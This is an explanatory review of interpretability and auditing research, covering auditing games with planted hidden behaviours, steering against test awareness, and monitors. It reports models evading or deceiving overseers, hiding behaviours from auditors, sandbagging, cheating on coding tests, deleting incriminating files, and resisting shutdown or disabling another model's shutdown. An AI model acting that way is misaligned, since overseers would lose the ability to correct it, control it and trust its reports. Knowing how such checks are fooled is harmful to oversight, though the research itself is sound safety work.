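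Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a similar conversational tool, released that October, that expands short instructions into test scenarios. Its developers ran 111 of them on 14 frontier models and elicited deception, attempts to escape oversight and cooperation with misuse. Nobody had planted these behaviours, so the results are more realistic than those of an auditing game, but there was also no list of correct answers to show what Petri had missed.

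*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a whole audit instead of comparing tools. A person working with an auditing agent examined five models. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it, and the audit caught all three. It flagged neither of the two harmless models, which matters just as much, because an auditor who called every model dangerous would also catch every saboteur.

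### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A single game can't show which tools are good in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and the others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the behaviour had appeared. Many of the resulting models confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One version of this training had the model imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour. A stricter version, called KTO, also penalised confessions. The researchers reported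 that the models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of replies to test prompts before KTO and about 2% afterwards. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of hiding it gave four models for each of the 14 behaviours.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it won if another model judged any of them right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every target with each of 13 sets of tools, for 896 runs per set.

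| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefills, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any one of the same three techniques, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

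None of the tools in this table reads the model's activations, and only steering needs access to them. The agent also tried three tools that do read activations: an SAE, an Activation Oracle (which answers questions about activations in ordinary language) and the logit lens (which shows which tokens the model would predict from a middle layer). It tried a different steering vector too, based on prefills that had made models confess. The Activation Oracle and the confession vector were the best of these four, but neither performed nearly as well as the three leading tools.

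The benefit of access to internals depended on how the model had been trained. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had learned by imitation to keep quiet about it, the five tools that use internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned their behaviour from conversations but were otherwise trained the same way, the tools changed the rate by less than one percentage point. On models that had gone through the stricter training, the agent's success rate was lower with the tools than without them, by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

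The hardest targets were the models with conversation training and KTO. On these, nine of the twelve added tools lowered the agent's success rate, and the best one raised it by only 2.1 points. The advantage of output-only tools therefore comes mostly from the document models, on which text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time. Text completion works well on them because it drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text, and a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own flaw is likely to write another one.

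SAEs had one striking success, on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent found the bias in only 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the bias in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with the Activation Oracle and in 15 with each of two output-only tools. This model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used while developing their tools. All 12 had learned by imitation to keep their behavior hidden, the condition in which activation tools later looked best. The activation tools may therefore have failed on the stricter models partly because nobody had tuned them on those models, although the competing tools hadn't been tuned on them either.

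None of the tools that use model internals helped with a model that praised Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had a helper and asked this model to write the user's side of the conversation, the model kept inventing users from Anthropic. The agent learned from this whom to impersonate, and it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

This comparison is not quite fair to activation tools. In the three best tools, a second model wrote varied prompts, and the agent could guide it with hints. The SAE and the other activation tools used 50 generic prompts. If a behaviour appears only when an Anthropic researcher is present, and none of the 50 prompts mentions one, the activations may contain nothing unusual. Output-only tools without a second model did no better than plain chat, so much of the best tools' lead came from the second model and not from the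 kind of access. Applying an SAE to the same varied prompts would be a better test.

The agent also failed to use evidence it had. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The SAE showed latents for the format of competitive-programming tasks, but the agent asked some generic coding questions and missed the cheating. It similarly misread Petri's summaries, mistaking a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic for a sycophantic one. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and suggest that it may narrow as agents improve. A person might have followed up the programming clue, which would help explain why SAEs led two human teams to the answer in Marks's game but did little for an agent running on a small model.

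AuditBench also cites a 2025 game by Taylor, Black and colleagues on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Auditors who could see only the models' outputs failed to identify the ones that were sandbagging. This is roughly what one would expect, since a model that lacks an ability and a model that hides it can give the same answers.

### Whether planted goals are easier to find

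The obvious objection to all of these games is that someone planted the target. Real misbehaviour would presumably develop over a long training process from many weak influences, rather than from a single set of documents. *AI Safety at the Frontier* raises this objection about Marks's game, and Anthropic raises it about its own agents.

There is some evidence for the objection. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of its representations. An agent that compared the model's activations before and after this training could identify the subject much more accurately than one that only prompted the model. Examining the model's internals clearly helped, but the result also gives a reason to distrust that advantage in auditing games. Researchers plant behaviours through narrow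 fine-tuning, so the games may favour activation tools by giving them unusually clean traces to find.

The usual reply is that auditors need a known answer, because otherwise nobody can tell a thorough audit that found nothing from a poor one that missed everything. This seems right, but it justifies using planted targets only as a first test. A tool that can't find a planted goal is unlikely to find a natural one, but success with a planted goal is much weaker evidence that the tool would find a natural one.

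Sheshadri and colleagues' better answer is to vary how they plant the target. They admit that nobody knows which kind of training comes closest to that of future models, and recommend testing tools on many kinds. If they had used only document models with the milder training, they would have concluded that most tools help, including interpretability tools. Varying the training also shows that the artificial set-up doesn't consistently favour one side. It leaves clean traces for activation tools, but it also produces models that output their training documents when prompted in the right format.

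Another Anthropic evaluation addresses the objection more directly. AI agents were given questions such as why a model had made a particular error. Some saw only the transcript. Others could also query the model's activations up to five times with one of three tools, each chosen because it had helped in earlier games on fine-tuned models. Agents did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of agents, even after manual and automated attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

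The tools sometimes helped. One described a model's activations as representing a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the agent see that misleading parameter names had caused the error. But on average they gave no advantage. A tool's success in an auditing game on fine-tuned models is therefore not a reliable sign that it will help elsewhere.

One argument for activation tools is that a transcript usually contains enough to explain an ordinary error, but a deceptive model would keep the explanation out of its transcript. The sandbagging game gives this argument some support. AuditBench is evidence against it, because activation tools did worst on the models trained most strictly not to confess. However, those models were trained not to talk about their behaviour, which is different from planning to deceive.

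### Whether the critics caused the change

Auditing games closely resemble what Casper and Räuker had asked for, but the researchers did not give that request as their reason. They said they wanted to check whether a model that behaves well is pursuing some aim of its own. Anthropic says it built auditing agents because audits take too much of researchers' time and nobody can tell whether they caught everything. AuditBench starts from the question of which tools an auditing agent should have, and cites neither the 2022 survey nor Casper's posts.

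However, Casper wrote in May 2024 that members of Anthropic's interpretability team were aware of his critique. Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson, who both worked on Marks's game, were also co-authors with Casper of the agenda by Sharkey and colleagues, which appeared two months before the game. They almost certainly knew of the demand for practical tests. But the game may not have been a response to it, since anyone who needed to validate an audit would probably have thought of planting something to find.

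Marks gave some credit for the field's turn toward practical applications to a Google DeepMind researcher who had argued for it. In the same exchange, that researcher was particularly excited about tasks that involve debugging or understanding a model, and said the auditing game had partly inspired this. So the documented influence is between the two labs. The critique may well have made such tests more welcome, and DeepMind later thanked Casper for making the argument early. But Anthropic's account suggests that it would have needed auditing games anyway, because it was about to start auditing its models before release.

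## Use in audits of released models

At least one company now uses interpretability tools, contrary to the bluntest form of the charge, that engineers do not use them at all. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers examined the model's activations as well as its behaviour. They reported the results in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a document published with the model to describe its tests, and called this the first such audit of a frontier language model that they knew of. Unlike in an auditing game, nobody had planted a flaw in the model. This made the setting more realistic, but it also meant the researchers had no right answer to check their findings against.

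### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

One of Anthropic's tests consists of 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, company emails show that a compliance scan will soon expose the model's misconduct, and a maintenance window lets it delete the evidence without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than 80% of the time that it seemed to be in a test, and a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in ordinary use.

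A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding the answers that contain such remarks would not solve the problem. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. Latents for fake content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety were each among the ten whose activations had grown most on at least one test of misbehaviour. On the 100 scenarios, the researchers measured activations only while the model read the prompt, so its own remarks about tests could not have caused the growth.

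The researchers then collected fourteen directions that might represent test awareness. Ten were SAE latents, and four came from pairs of short prompts. One of these four was the model's activations on "The following is a fictional scenario" minus its activations on the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They steered the model away from each direction in turn. The model mentioned tests less often in every case, and for some directions it also began to misbehave. The highest rates of misbehavior were 8–9% of scenarios, and most of the other directions produced rates between 0% and 5%. Steering against ten random latents at the same strength produced no bad actions, so disturbing the model was not enough by itself to cause the misbehavior.

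Sonnet 4.5 is usually reported to have scored 0% when it recognised the tests and about 8% when it did not. The 8% figure is close to the highest of fourteen results, and nobody knows which direction best matches the model's behaviour in real use. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in its December 2025 post that the tests had measured test awareness instead of alignment. Anthropic concluded only that test awareness explained part of the improvement over earlier models, because even the most effective direction left Sonnet 4.5 below Sonnet 4's 11%.

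The effect also varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always remarked on the test, and steering produced at most a few bad actions, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. In scenarios about financial crime, steering produced no bad actions.

Anthropic named some weaknesses of the experiment. The researchers set the strength of the steering by trial and error. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the deliberation that usually accompanies such behaviour, so the steering may simply have damaged its reasoning. A direction might also mix test awareness with something like ethical concern, in which case removing it would make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad conduct, but could not rule it out.

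### What sparse autoencoders and circuits added

DeepMind's researchers observed that SAEs had not beaten simple steering in this audit, even though the field had spent years on SAEs partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions. Both methods were forms of steering, one using directions from SAE latents and the other using directions from prompt pairs. In a further experiment with longer conversations, one latent and one prompt pair each increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. Anthropic had scaled the two kinds of direction differently, so this was not a controlled comparison. Even so, a rough tie is a poor result for the SAE, because it has to be trained, while a prompt pair takes seconds to write.

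The SAE also helped direct the researchers' attention to test awareness. This is the kind of unprompted discovery for which DeepMind still values SAEs. But Anthropic's other reason for making test awareness its main subject was that the model had begun to mention tests more often. Anyone who read the transcripts would have noticed that, so the researchers might well have investigated test awareness without an SAE.

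Nobody traced a circuit to get the 8% figure, and DeepMind describes the steering as a use of model internals for control, with little understanding involved. The case is therefore good evidence that engineers benefit from access to a model's activations, but hardly any evidence that they need to understand its mechanisms.

Steering comes close to meeting Casper's criterion of controlling a system competitively. DeepMind's team could not think of another method that it expected to do better here. The team thought the obvious alternative, writing more convincing tests, would be difficult because the model can recognise text written by another AI.

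### Gemini and the shutdown script

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind explained, without needing activations, why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes tried to disable a script that would have shut it down, a behaviour first reported by Palisade Research. When Gemini was warned about a shutdown but still failed to comply, it always wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. To check whether conflicting instructions were the cause, the team ran five versions of the test 1,000 times each.

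| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Explicit priority for the shutdown over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same priority, with the model told it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

The 7% figure makes Gemini look worse than it was, because the team counted any delay as a failure, even if the model only tried to hand in its answers early. The instructions that gave the shutdown priority also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each.

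This result strongly supports the simplest-method-first rule, because the team tested its hypothesis with a prediction that could have failed and needed only a prompt to do so. Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's version of the test. DeepMind took this as further evidence that small differences in wording have large effects. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and also finds that wording matters. The models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most general rules.

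A commenter objected that the team had explained away the interesting part. The commenter argued that staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a model that resists shutdown to finish its mathematics is reasoning in just the way safety researchers fear, and that a clearer instruction fixes one instance without changing that reasoning. Someone replied that obedience to instructions and the needs of this particular task explain the whole result, so it isn't evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation. Both may be right, since they disagree mainly about which question the experiment should answer.

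Prompting may also explain less of models' behavior in newer cases. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had worked well together before. The lead researcher told the magazine that her prompts did not stress the importance of finishing any task.

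In DeepMind's own study, the chain of thought also left open how Gemini would behave if it believed the shutdown threat was real. In the version with a warning, the chain of thought in 89% of the failures included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. DeepMind admits that the model may have understood that it faced no real threat. The two cases are less opposed than they look, because researchers would need something like Anthropic's steering to answer the question.

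### The later system cards

Jack Lindsey's team also worked on the audit of Claude Opus 4.5, in which Anthropic again investigated test awareness. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE latents as "practical tools" for investigating the model's behaviour. Attribution graphs come from Anthropic's circuit tracing, so by then a method from circuit research had been used in a release audit.

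The steering experiment gave a weaker result on Opus 4.6. Anthropic's card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and little effect on other tests. This may mean that the model helps with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Anthropic also suggested that checking whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises a harmful request, in which case it would check in real use too and behave as well as it did in the tests. thezvi thought it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right.

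Anthropic has since extended this work from a few test scenarios to the training process. hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that flags unusual transcripts from training. It also reports that steering the model toward positive emotions made destructive actions more frequent. Anthropic used similar probing on Claude Opus 4.7. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 still sometimes acts recklessly to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" when it takes them.

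If that last finding is correct, it matters in practice because the two kinds of model need different fixes. A model that does not represent an action as forbidden needs clearer instructions, while one that does and takes the action anyway needs different training. Behaviour alone may not distinguish the two. The finding depends on how well the researchers can read this representation from activations.

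### Activations described in words

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of a new tool, the company wrote that SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", so a researcher has to interpret their output. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces the interpretation directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives the activations *h* for a single token and writes a few short paragraphs. The other sees only this text and tries to reproduce the activations as *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair when *ĥ* is close to *h*, and the score is the fraction of variance explained:

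$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A pair that always predicted the average would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. Anthropic's tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be thinking at the end of a passage. They also checked whether the copies had developed a private code by paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. These changes should have ruined the reconstruction if the copies were using such a code, but they made only a small difference.

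An NLA helped explain a real fault in Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They began to suspect faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and later found such examples. This is ordinary debugging, and it meets the spirit of Casper's demand. However, there was no baseline, and an engineer who saw Russian answers to English prompts might have checked the training data without the NLA.

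In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's output indicated that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and references to deception appeared only at the point where it gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive. They then used circuit tracing as an independent check, though it is slower and less convenient than the NLA. The resulting attribution graph confirmed that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's.

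Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for test awareness that Opus 4.6 did not mention. They described the activations at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions. It was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them. Writing more realistic tests may therefore be an easier alternative to steering than DeepMind expected, although nobody has compared the two on the same scenarios.

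### Descriptions that may be invented

The main objection to these tools is that some of their output is made up. Researchers can check an NLA's claims about the text given to the model. According to figures cited in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, such claims from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tool were right 64% of the time about general themes, but only 24% of the time about specific details. Auditors want claims about what the model was thinking, which researchers can't check in the same way.

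Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it recurs over several tokens. Among claims about the text, the recurring ones were true more often. But a tool with a consistent bias would repeat the same mistake at every token, so recurrence is weaker evidence for claims that nobody can check.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* tests this worry on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the researchers added a sentence about the need to destroy Carthage to every starting summary, training quickly removed it. In another experiment, they asked Claude to make every statement in the summaries false. The resulting natural language autoencoder (NLA) explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even the normal NLA became less reliable with training, as its share of plausible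 claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a description is true. SAE researchers had learned much the same about their own reconstruction scores. The false descriptions nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for good reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with that last word, explained 67% of the variance.

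The experiment used a small model and a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic's Qwen experiment, and Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6 made claims that were far more accurate. The result weakens the argument from reconstruction, but it does not affect the Russian case, where the researchers confirmed the description by finding the faulty data. NLAs look safest as a source of guesses that someone then checks by other means, as Anthropic recommends.

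Activation oracles answer researchers' questions, which makes their made-up answers harder to detect. If an auditor asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could move an oracle's scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, when asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers had trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, so better training might help.

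NLAs also helped AI agents without access to the training data find the hidden objective from Marks's auditing game, while SAEs did not. But when the agents could search only the early training data, which contained the documents about the objective, the search worked so well that an NLA added nothing.

### Monitors for a product in use

An audit happens once, but a company that wants to catch misuse has to check requests as they arrive. NLAs can't be used for this because they generate about 500 tokens for every activation they describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find them impractical for more than about ten thousand tokens of a single transcript, and suggest that SAEs or linear probes might work at larger scales.

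For a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, an NLA needs several hundred million times as many multiplications as a linear probe. The probe multiplies each of 2,304 activations by a weight for each token. The NLA has to run a copy of the model, with more than two billion parameters, about 500 times. At roughly one multiplication per parameter, that is over a trillion multiplications. The probe also needs no extra run of the model, because the model already computes the activations when it answers the user.

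DeepMind's interpretability team counts probes that detect misuse among the useful results of working with model internals. These probes did very well on harmful requests in the team's research tests, but ordinary use is harder because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 to the chat model asks for help with a bomb, and a probe catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million requests, it will catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones but also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in ten will be real, so the company can't simply block everything the probe flags. It could instead pass flagged requests to a slower, more accurate check.

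False alarms are a problem for companies using any kind of classifier. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the classifiers guarding Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless requests.

### Decisions and outside checks

It is harder to show that this work changed any release decision. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the steered model behaved no worse than its predecessors, so the result gave Anthropic little reason to withhold the model. The clearest effect of the result was on how much the company trusted its own tests.

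Anthropic changed its overall assessment of misalignment in 2026 because of a different kind of evidence. In the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low. It attributed this to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, kept the rating at low.

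Both cards refer to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Part of the argument is that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four grounds for this, including its alignment assessment, the part of an audit to which interpretability contributed for Opus 4.6. It lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than it believes. The steering experiments and NLAs are supposed to measure test awareness, so their accuracy matters to the argument.

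Developers have mostly assessed these tools themselves, often using their own models. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the NLA's claims were true, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents that used NLAs in the auditing game. The researchers checked some of the automated grades by hand. For test awareness, two of them graded 186 descriptions and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%. This is a reasonable check on the grader, but it can't establish whether the descriptions are true.

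Outside groups have checked other parts of the problem. METR, an independent evaluation group, tested Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked, compared with earlier models. Anthropic concluded from this that the ability was probably not new, and that training had made the model more inclined to act on it.

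Anthropic released its code and several trained NLAs, so outsiders can test the methods on open models, as in the Qwen experiment. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently in evaluations. Researchers who train such a model know how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, so they can check whether steering restores that behaviour.

The results on Claude are harder to check, because repeating the steering requires access to the model's activations. One result was purely behavioural. Opus 4.6's instructions rewarded even numbers, so it gave them to a user who had asked for odd ones. Even this result did not seem to recur when Anthropic's researchers tried it on the public version of the model.
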